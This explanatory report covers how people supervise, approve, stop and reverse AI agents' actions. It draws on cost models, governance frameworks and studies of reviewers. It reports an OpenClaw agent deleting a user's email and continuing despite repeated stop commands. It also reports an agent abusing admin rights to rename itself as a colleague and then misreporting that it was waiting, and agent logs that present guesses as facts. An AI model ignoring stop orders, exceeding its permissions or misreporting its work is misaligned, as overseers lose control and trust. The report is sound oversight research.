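# Human supervision, stopping and override of AI agents in the economy: how it works, how it is measured and who pays

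## What human override means and why it is made a condition of deployment

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that pursues a task over several steps using tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Companies now let agents pay invoices, change records, write and deploy software, and trade, often with little human involvement. Human override means a person blocking, changing, stopping or reversing an agent's actions or decisions. It depends on override infrastructure, meaning the permissions, logs, approval points, stop controls, trained staff and procedures that make intervention possible. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that policymakers, developers and the organisations that deploy agents agree that human oversight is a priority, and that the EU's AI Act requires it. They think current products do little to support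 it.

### The OpenClaw mailbox case

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her real email inbox. The agent ran on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

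The real inbox was much larger. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills that window, the agent's software replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. According to Yue, her instruction disappeared during compaction.

The agent then posted a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue told it not to, but screenshots described in The Indian Express's *When AI agents misfire* show that it went ahead and continued despite several more commands to stop. She could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and stopped it by killing all the processes there.

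How much mail Yue lost is less certain. Goldman wrote that it was the entire inbox, while the agent reported afterwards that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* more cautiously describes an attempt to delete. All of these accounts rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and she admitted a gap in her diagnosis. In a post that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and had not worked out whether she missed one.

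People tend to use "oversight" to mean several different acts. The table separates them, and its last column applies each one to a hypothetical company whose agent reads and pays suppliers' invoices.

| Act | What the person does | Yue's mailbox | The invoice-paying agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervising | Watches what the agent does and plans | She saw the deletion plan | A clerk follows the queue of payments |
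| Approving | Gives or refuses consent before an action | The agent went ahead without asking | A payment waits until the clerk releases it |
| Overriding one decision | Blocks or changes a single action and leaves the agent running | Her objection to the plan had no effect | The clerk rejects one payment and the rest go out |
| Stopping | Ends all further action | Messages failed; killing the processes worked | The clerk cuts the agent's access to the bank |
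| Reversing | Undoes effects that have already occurred | Fetching mail back from trash and archive | The company recalls a payment or asks the supplier to return it |

A person can have one of these powers without having another. Yue could see what was happening but could not change it from where she was, and stopping the agent later did not restore any messages. Her approval rule was also weaker than it looked. An approval point is a place in a workflow where the agent *must* wait for a person's consent. Yue had written a request to wait, in the same conversation that the software was compressing. The agent copied the rule into its permanent memory file only after the deletions, and even there it would still have been an instruction to the model, with nothing to stop the agent if the model didn't follow it.

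A human "in the loop" consents before the agent acts, while a human "on the loop" watches it act and can step in. Mitchell and colleagues use "in the loop" more broadly, for people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. They trace the idea to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses become training material. The narrow sense is more useful for deciding about deployment because it identifies the points where the agent cannot act without a person's consent. Yue had put herself in the loop. Once her rule was gone she was on the loop without knowing it, and once her messages had no effect she could only watch.

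The provider supplies the AI system, and the deployer puts it to use. Yue was both the deployer and the supervisor of her agent. Each party controls a part of override that the other can't easily supply. The provider decides whether the product has a stop control that works from a phone, while the deployer decides which accounts the agent can reach and who is watching. Mitchell and colleagues argue that in practice the burden falls almost entirely on users, who are told in guidelines and product messages to review and double-check but have virtually no tools for doing so.

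### Human sovereignty

In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), professors at the Business and Technology University in Georgia, describe an economy in which people share economic action with AI agents, robots and automated protocols. They argue that people must keep what they call human sovereignty, the capacity to set goals, supervise automated action, interpret exceptions, and stop or correct systems when necessary. People need not perform every task, but they remain responsible for the system's purpose and limits, for handling exceptions, and for the final override.

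Human-sovereignty capacity is what an institution can actually do when it needs to set a goal, judge an exception or stop an agent. Human-in-the-loop design is not enough, they write, if the person is only "a symbolic approver without time, competence or authority". A clerk who must release hundreds of payments before the bank's cut-off has no time to check them. One who has never dealt with suppliers lacks the competence to tell a genuine change of bank details from a fraudulent one, and one whose manager reverses every refusal has no authority. All three would still appear on an organisation chart as human oversight.

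The mailbox case suggests that the list should also include a control connected to the agent. Yue was as competent as anyone, had full authority over her own email, and noticed the plan early enough to object to it, but she had no such control. Gondauri and Batiashvili go on to say that institutions need trained personnel, escalation protocols, audit trails, legal responsibility and governance structures. These requirements should also include a stop control that works regardless of what the model does with a message.

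Their paper is conceptual, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that override works or that firms have it. Its central formula is

AC = F(H, K, M, R, P, C, En, T, Ω)

where AC is "action capacity", the ability of an economic system to select, carry out, verify, correct and govern action. H is human judgement and oversight, K conventional capital, M the capacity of models and software agents, R robots, P the quality of protocols, C computing power, En energy, T auditable trust, and Ω uncertainty and institutional constraints. The authors call this an organising framework and did not estimate it. F has no stated shape, which leaves open the question that matters most here: can an organisation make up for a shortage of H with more of M or C? If it can, human oversight is one input among several, and a firm may economise on it like any other. A condition of deployment requires that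 it can't, so that below some level of H no amount of computing power will do. Gondauri and Batiashvili do hold something close to this view (they call human sovereignty "the central normative condition"), but they argue for it from legitimacy and accountability, and the formula adds nothing to that.

The paper's data, which cover AI investment and adoption, industrial robots, data-centre electricity and jobs, don't settle it either. As a stand-in for H, the paper uses a World Economic Forum projection that 170 million jobs will be created and 92 million displaced by 2030. It concedes that this projection does not measure anyone's capacity for oversight, and it leaves indicators that would, such as the frequency of overrides, to later research. It also counts override among the costs of an agentic economy, along with monitoring, delay and model error. So even by the paper's own account, more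 human control is not automatically better, and somebody has to show that its benefits exceed its costs.

"Sovereignty" can also mean a state's control of its own data centres and models, but a state could own all of these and still run agents that none of its officials can stop.

### The argument for a deployment condition

The case for requiring override before deployment goes roughly like this:

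1. Agents err in ways that tests do not foresee.
2. Some of the resulting effects are irreversible.
3. Someone has to answer for them.
4. Therefore an agent's authority to act should not exceed its deployer's ability to correct it.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work across many contexts without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions an agent might take, let alone all the ways it might fail. Testing many-step behaviour is also much more expensive than testing single answers. Yue's agent, for example, seemed to do well in a trial that lasted weeks, then failed in the real inbox, which was larger. A larger test inbox would have exposed this fault, but somebody would first have had to suspect that size mattered.

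Known error rates also compound over many steps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on individual steps "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". If the steps fail independently and nothing corrects mistakes along the way, the chance of completing all 20 steps without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% accuracy per step, it is about 82%. Better models improve these odds a great deal, and Anadkat expects agents to need less checking as measurement methods improve. But this calculation can't include faults whose rate nobody knows.

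Some of an agent's actions are easier to undo than others. A person can usually retrieve trashed mail for a while. A bank may recall a payment if it acts quickly, or the recipient may agree to return the money. But Mitchell and colleagues also list harms such as leaking sensitive information or making private data public. Once people have read the information, an administrator cannot undo the disclosure, so any correction has to come before the agent acts.

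The demand that someone answer for an agent's actions is moral and legal, not something an experiment can establish. Yue's case came up on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, where Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, warned of "accountability laundering", by which she means companies blaming the algorithm. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, writes that it remains open whether the user, the developer or the lack of regulation is responsible. OpenClaw produced an apology and a promise that it would not happen again, but an agent can't compensate anyone or lose its job. People and organisations have to answer instead, and this connects responsibility to override, because a clerk held responsible for payments she had no means of stopping is a scapegoat for the company.

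The three premises do not entail the conclusion, since someone could accept them all and still deploy, arguing that the gains outweigh the occasional disaster. The argument also needs a judgement about who bears the loss. A deployer may risk its own mailbox, but it has a much weaker claim to risk its suppliers' money or its customers' records.

The conclusion also compares two things, authority and correction, and an organisation can adjust either. A rough measure of what is at stake is

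loss = harmful actions per minute × minutes to stop × cost of each action × share that nobody can recover

Suppose the invoice-paying agent starts sending €2,000 a minute to a wrong account, and the payments stop 45 minutes later. The company loses €90,000, or €45,000 if the bank recovers half. It can reduce the loss by stopping the agent sooner or by limiting how much the agent may pay in an hour. If it can do neither, then on this argument the agent shouldn't be paying invoices yet, although it might still prepare them.

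### The objection that people are slower and less accurate

The main objection is that the person is often the weaker part of the system. Agents produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. People accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and long use of automation weakens the skills they need to catch its mistakes. Requiring a person's consent may therefore slow everything down and add new errors.

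In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 payments, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 5 of the 10 but also holds back 30 correct payments, so the number of mistakes rises from 10 to 35. If each wrong payment loses €2,000 and each needless delay costs €50, the loss still falls from €20,000 to €11,500, before counting the reviewer's wages. If a wrong payment loses only €100, the same review doubles the loss from €1,000 to €2,000. Comparing the error rates of person and agent is therefore not enough to show whether review is worthwhile. The reviewer has to catch errors that the agent makes, and those errors have to be expensive enough for the savings to outweigh the cost of review.

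The usual reply is that override can be selective. Breeanna Whitehead, who runs an AI operations consultancy, told Goldman that some tasks go entirely to the agent, some get a quick review, and some stay with people. One client wanted to automate all communication with investors. The agent drafted well but couldn't tell when a funder was losing interest, so it kept writing the drafts and a person decided whether to send them.

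Override can also be partly automatic. A payment limit, or a halt that triggers after an unusual number of deletions, works at machine speed, so no one has to react faster than the agent. A person still sets the rule in advance, and someone must be able to change it and decide what happens after a halt.

Supporters of this reply tend to overlook that selecting the cases that deserve a person's attention seems to require knowing where the agent will fail, and the argument started from the premise that this can't be known. The problem is worse when the agent does the selecting. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, told Goldman about security agents that investigate alerts themselves and decide which ones to escalate to a person. He stressed that they work within tight bounds, and they do spare analysts thousands of warnings. But if such an agent misjudges an attack as harmless,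 no analyst may ever see it.

The solution, where there is one, is to choose which actions need human consent by what they can do, regardless of how likely the agent is to get them wrong. Emptying an inbox is clearly a drastic step, even to someone who knows nothing about compaction. A limit of, say, twenty deletions without consent would have caught it, provided the mail system enforced the limit and the agent couldn't change it.

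## Deciding what an agent may do alone

Other limits on an agent also need to be enforced outside the model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises companies to prefer deterministic limits, which are fixed rules that ordinary software applies the same way every time. If an agent should not use a tool, the company removes its access to the tool instead of instructing it not to use the tool, because the instruction could disappear, as Summer Yue's did.

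A deployer can set such limits in six steps: list the systems the agent can reach; sort its possible actions by how much loss they could cause and how easily they can be undone; give it its own identity and the narrowest permissions that let it work; cap its spending, speed and hours; decide where it needs approval; and name an owner.

### Listing and sorting the actions

The list should record whether the agent can only read each system or can also change it. The invoice-paying agent needs the mailbox where invoices arrive, the purchase orders, the supplier database and the bank's payment interface. If it can write to the supplier database, it can redirect money without making a payment itself, by changing an account number. An agent that operates a computer through its screen and browser has a much longer list, because it can do whatever a person could do at that computer. The drug company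 MSD, a case study in IMDA's framework, shortens the list by confining the agents inside its suppliers' software to that software by default, because their behaviour across several platforms may not have been tested.

Dayos, a Singapore automation company, decided what an agent could do alone by scoring each type of IT support ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets alone, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

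Dayos treats everything in the automated group as fully reversible, which seems too optimistic. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the person who received it may already have copied confidential files. Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how soon somebody notices it.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on what it did outside the agent. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a language model annotated 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. Most of these runs were question-answering tasks, so the proportions may not carry over to business software. The paper also describes how a restored agent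 can send a payment that has already gone out. Payment software normally recognises a repeated request by an identifying key, but the model writes the request afresh, and the new request may not match the old key. A company that can roll back its agent therefore shouldn't class the agent's payments as reversible.

### Identity, permissions and limits

In another run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Without those rights it couldn't have renamed the account that way, and a time limit would have ended the wait.

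IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and linking it to a responsible person or department in a central register. Permissions should expire, the agent should not be able to pass them on, and nobody should give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. If the invoice agent used the finance director's login, the bank could not tell her payments from the agent's, and blocking the agent's access would block hers too. IMDA concedes that current identity systems do not work well for agents that act for several people or create further agents.

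A daily limit per payee can catch a fault that an hourly spending cap misses. Suppose the company pays 2,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, at €1,500 on average, for a total of €3 million a day or €375,000 an hour. An hourly cap has to be higher than that, say €500,000, or it will halt ordinary work on a busy morning. Now suppose a fault sends an extra €2,000 a minute to a wrong account. This adds €120,000 an hour, which keeps the total just under the cap. A limit of €20,000 per payee per day would stop the fault after ten minutes, though staff would have to set higher limits for large suppliers.

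Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, enforces a ceiling of this kind in hardware. Before each monthly payroll, its human resources director issues the payroll agent a signed credential that sets which employee records it may use, which expense claims qualify, and the maximum bank transfer (base salaries plus a margin). A protected area of the processor checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives salary figures or account numbers, so a malicious message can't trick it into revealing them. This is the company's own description, published in IMDA's framework, and it gives no figures on how often the check blocked an action or failed to block one it should have.

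Approval points work best when the agent lacks the permission to complete the action. The invoice agent can create a payment, but only a clerk's login can release it. IMDA recommends approval points for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its job. If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse the action.

It also matters how much each approval covers. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command (a direct instruction to the operating system) is permanent for that project or command. CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious, but this relies on software recognising the danger. Similarly, a clerk at the invoice company who approves a supplier's first bill has not reviewed the next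 fifty bills from that supplier.

For the invoice agent, the controls might look like this:

| Control | Setting | What enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Reads supplier records but can't edit them | The database rejects changes from the agent's account |
| Identity | Its own login, valid for one working day | The company's login system |
| Payees | Only bank accounts that staff have entered | The payment software compares each account with the list |
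| Spending | €20,000 per payee per day and €500,000 an hour in total | The payment software keeps running totals and rejects any excess |
| Approval | Larger payments wait | The bank accepts a release only from a clerk's login |

The owner is the person who can change these settings, receives the alerts and answers for the results. PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, has such a "use case owner" for an agent that drafts reports, while other teams advise on risk, build the software and check the drafts. Without one named owner, each team could assume that another was supervising the agent.

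### Delegating permission to pay

Agents that shop for someone raise a harder problem, because the merchant and the bank have to know what the buyer permitted. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to address this, and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards.

AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, represents permission as two signed digital documents. A Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy a particular order, and a Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. Both refer to the merchant's signed version of the order through a hash, a short code computed from its contents. If anyone alters the price or the goods, the code no longer matches.

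When the buyer is present, she sees the finished order and signs for it on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary code with no language model behind it. When she is absent, she signs an "open" mandate in advance that lists her constraints. The agent later finds an order and signs a "closed" mandate for it with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider (the company that supplies the card or account details) both check the order against her constraints. These checks must run in deterministic code, because AP2's designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

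A spending cap works here only if code can test it. A sample mandate in AP2's older version 0.1 documentation describes the purchase as "some cool red shoes in my size". It has an expiry time and requires the goods to be refundable, but it doesn't specify a merchant or a maximum price, so the agent could have bought shoes at any price without violating it.

AP2 gives the buyer few ways to withdraw. If she is present, she can refuse until she signs. After that, the specification has no cancellation step, only rules for using the mandates as evidence in a dispute. If she is absent, her open mandate stays valid until it expires. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish, but describes no way to revoke a mandate earlier. The credential provider seems the best place to intervene, because the agent needs payment details from it before buying anything.

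Reuse of mandates is another weak point. The agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, which should prevent it from buying twice on one permission. But this relies on the agent to comply, and the agent is the one participant that nobody is supposed to trust, so a careful credential provider would keep its own record of the mandates it has honoured.

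The Banking Industry Architecture Network (BIAN) criticized version 0.1 for both problems. According to BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, an approved agent could make purchases of any size, and removing it meant manually updating every payment processor. BIAN stands to benefit from this criticism because it is promoting its own additional layer. Version 0.2's constraints largely address the complaint about purchase size, but the complaint about removing agents still seems fair.

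BIAN lists Visa and Mastercard among AP2's supporters. A company that lets an agent pay by card should still ask its card issuer how to cancel the agent's credential and how soon the cancellation takes effect, because AP2 doesn't specify either. As of 28 July 2026, Lumar, a vendor that assesses how ready websites are for agents, had found pilots of AP2 but no verified third-party production use. Because AP2 is designed around a merchant's checkout, a company that pays supplier invoices by bank transfer would probably do better to copy Terminal 3's signed credential.

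### When a review is worth its cost

The invoice company still has to decide which payments wait for a clerk. Let p be the chance that a payment is wrong, L the loss that nobody can recover if it goes out, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the company pays c and still loses p × L × (1 − d) on average, through errors that the reviewer misses. The review is therefore worthwhile when

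p × L × d > c

Suppose that 0.5% of payments are wrong and that a reviewer who stays attentive catches 80% of the errors. A review takes five minutes of a clerk's time at €48 an hour, so the review cost c is €4. If a wrong payment is never recovered, the loss L is its full amount, and the threshold for review is 4 / (0.005 × 0.8) = €1,000. If 30% of the day's 2,000 payments exceed this threshold, and these payments average €4,000, there are 600 reviews a day.

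If errors are equally common in small and large payments, the company would lose €15,000 a day with no review at all. The 600 reviews cost €2,400 and prevent €9,600 of that loss. Reviewing the other 1,400 payments as well would cost another €5,600 and prevent only €2,400. (This ignores correct payments that reviewers wrongly hold back. If they delay 3% of them at a cost of €50 each, c rises to about €5.50 and the threshold to about €1,375.)

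The estimate most likely to be wrong is p, the error rate. The threshold should be €5,000 if p is 0.1% and €250 if it is 2%. Underestimating p costs the company more than overestimating it. If the true rate is 0.1% and the company keeps its €1,000 threshold, it spends €2,400 a day on reviews that prevent €1,920 of losses. If the true rate is 2%, it loses €12,000 a day on the 1,400 payments that nobody checks, and could prevent €9,600 of that by spending €5,600 on reviews.

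Testing narrows the uncertainty slowly. Five errors in a trial of 1,000 payments give an estimate of 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%, so the threshold could be anywhere from roughly €3,100 down to €430. A trial with no errors can be even more misleading, because the estimate of p is then zero, which implies that the company need not review anything. An agent with a true error rate of 0.3% would make no errors in 1,000 payments about one time in 20.

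A single value of p for all payments is also too crude. If 5% of payments that follow a change of bank details are wrong, the threshold for those is €100. A fraudster who learns that the usual threshold is €1,000 will send invoices for €990, so the company should also check a random sample of payments below the threshold. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes two teams that do something similar. A second model rates its confidence in each output, and the teams send the doubtful ones to experts and check a sample of the rest.

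For large payments, this rule agrees with choosing approval points by what an action can do, however reliable the agent seems. At €400,000, a review is worthwhile if the chance of error exceeds 4 / (400,000 × 0.8), or 1 in 80,000. To show with 95% confidence that the agent does better than this, the company would need about 240,000 payments without an error, which would take 120 working days. No new agent has such a record, and even a long record is little evidence about a fault that appears only when conditions change. Estimates of p are useful mainly for the many small payments, where errors are common enough to count and the company can afford them.

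### What companies and products do now

Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered the relevant question, 68% said their agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed separately, 16 had fixed the sequence of their agent's tasks in advance. One team's agent diagnoses faults in live systems but can only write reports for engineers, and another's has the same access rights as the employee using it.

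The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events and collected the data from April to November 2025, so they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The number of steps is a poor measure of risk on its own, because an agent can read forty documents without harming anyone and then pay the wrong supplier in one step.

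A newer case study, *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), reports a median of two human interventions per request, and a mean of 2.9, in work on two financial software platforms. People steered, clarified and reviewed, so they remained involved, but this does not show that the agent had to wait for their consent.

Off-the-shelf products seem to have fewer controls, or at least fewer documented ones. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. They found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others run autonomously with no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a company can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so it could not stop a faulty invoice agent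 without also stopping agents that are working normally.

Only eight of the 30 agents had documented limits on what their tools may do, and nine had documented sandboxing, which isolates the agent from other systems. Staufer and colleagues found no safeguards against harmful actions for another nine. HubSpot Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically after an event, such as an invoice agent that starts whenever an email arrives, can run without it.

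A control may exist without being documented, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive corrections or comments. Still, the restraint that Pan and colleagues found offers little reassurance to a company buying an agent, because 17 of the 20 teams they interviewed had built their own systems and could build in the limits as well.

Singapore's framework covers organisations that buy AI agents as well as those that build them. The government's January announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presented it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

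IMDA's framework leaves unclear which payments need human approval. IMDA lists making payments among the irreversible actions that may need it, which could mean 2,000 approvals a day for the invoice company. Elsewhere IMDA describes agents that need consent only above a "predefined amount", and it accepts that continuous oversight of everything becomes impractical at scale. It doesn't explain how to choose the amount, so a company following the framework still needs something like the p × L × d rule.

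IMDA is more specific about suppliers. It tells companies to ask suppliers for access keys with limited scope, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of every tool the agent uses. If a product lacks these, the company should consider another product, build its own, or give the agent a narrower job, such as preparing payments that only a clerk can send.

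## Reviewing an agent's actions without losing attention

The invoice company's clerks review 600 payments each day, of which about three are wrong, worth €12,000 together. The reviews cost €2,400 a day, so they pay for themselves only if the clerks catch at least 20% of the errors. It is hard to stay attentive when 199 of every 200 payments are correct.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Before releasing a payment, a clerk has to know what the agent is about to do, what will happen if she agrees, why the payment seems right, and what she could do instead. Her screen might look like this:

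| The clerk needs | What the screen shows | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action | €4,000 to a named supplier, with the account number | The payment waiting at the bank |
| Its effect | The money leaves at 16:00, and after that the company has to ask for it back | The bank's rules |
| The evidence | Invoice, order and delivery note side by side, and a note that the account number changed nine days ago | The company's own records |
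| The alternatives | Hold the payment, reject it, or ring the supplier on the number already on file | The payment software |

Agent products often show a trace, a running log of the agent's reasoning and steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people find errors using a trace. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right figure. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that listed three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held only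 two.

A log like this is too long, so the one guess that matters is hard to find among dozens of routine steps. It can also be false, because the agent writes it and any mistakes the agent makes about its own work appear as facts.

Shortening the log solves only part of the problem. In a second study, also with 12 people, participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

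A third study compared the trace alone with the trace plus an improved checklist. Participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 without it. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the checklist (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than without it (3.6). The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's trace, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met got a green tick.

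This is why the last column of the clerk's table matters. Anthropic came to a similar view about the software that vets commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this software sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A clerk needs more evidence than that, but she should get it from the order and the bank record, with the agent's summary placed below them.

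### The irony of automation

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state, so they are less prepared to take over when it fails.

"Not paying attention" covers several problems. A clerk shows automation bias when she accepts the agent's suggestion although the evidence in front of her contradicts it, which can happen even on the first payment of the morning. Approval fatigue builds up over many prompts until she stops reading what she approves, and a break helps. She loses situation awareness when she no longer knows what the agent has been doing, for example that it has already paid this supplier twice this week. Skill decay takes longer to develop, and a break doesn't reverse it. A clerk who hasn't matched an invoice to an order by hand for a year may read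 a forged invoice carefully and see nothing odd about it.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents take over the work, people have fewer occasions to look for evidence, doubt a claim or build up knowledge of the task. They are left to approve the agent's work, but approving it well requires the expertise they are losing. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train and evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careless approval even more likely.

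Mitchell and colleagues infer a lasting decline in people's ability to review agents' work from decades of research on older automation and from recent studies that did not measure such a decline directly. They call the evidence for agents "emerging". One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not test whether those people became worse at catching an agent's errors. Other studies record the shortcuts that developers take. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026), for instance, describes developers treating test results as a guarantee that code was correct. That is good evidence of how people review agents now, but it can't show that the same people used to review better. Programmers also complain that supervising agents is stultifying, but these are self-reports. A direct test would follow reviewers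 for months and compare them with colleagues who still do the work by hand.

Critics reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This explains why supervising an agent is harder, but people could still learn to do it.

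Their remedies address different parts of the problem:

- **Deliberate friction.** The reviewer records her own decision before she sees the agent's, or answers a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a high-stakes approval.
- **Rotation and breaks.** Reviewers move between tasks, and shifts divide long or risky work among several people.
- **Fatigue training.** Reviewers learn to recognise when their own attention is fading.
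- **Practice without the agent.** Reviewers regularly do the underlying task themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues also want the reviewer to gain nothing from an approval. They draw these proposals from research in other settings and haven't tested them on people who review agents. They concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Rotation and breaks don't depend on the reviewer realising she is tired.

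### How people respond to approval prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its users before it ran a command or changed a file, so its records show how people respond to thousands of approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions. The Decoder reported that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Anthropic's study also found that interruptions increased with experience, from 5% of turns to 9%.

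Experienced users seem to approve fewer steps in advance and interrupt the agent more often while it works. That could be a sensible way to use their attention. But users who must approve every command can refuse a bad one, so they have less reason to interrupt, and some of the increase in interruptions may come from the change of setting. Anthropic also notes that some users may just be configuring the product to their taste. None of these figures show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

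More recent figures look worse for approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, which proves little by itself because most commands are harmless. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. If users can turn off approval prompts, they will tend to do so as they tire of them.

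Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

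If the invoice company's clerks did no better than 13.6%, their reviews would prevent about €1,630 of losses a day and cost €2,400. Clerks might do better, because they know the suppliers and answer for the money, while the testers had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic was also promoting a product that replaces these prompts, so it had an interest in showing that they work badly. Low stakes explain the decline within a session less easily, but the post doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, and testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have differed from the rest.

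### Whether people correct what is wrong

Even people who examine an agent's work often miss its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

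In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check, such as running an example or asking the agent to look again. In 23 cases they did nothing more specific than that. In one task, which was to total a member's charges, the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases and misread it in five of those.

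Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results support Mitchell and colleagues' call for practice in the underlying task. They also count against relying on fatigue training, since people who feel sure of their work have no reason to take a break.

Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Performance also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. The feedback may have caused the improvement, or participants may have got used to the tasks.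 A company could provide such feedback through seeded tests, in which it plants known errors among real cases.

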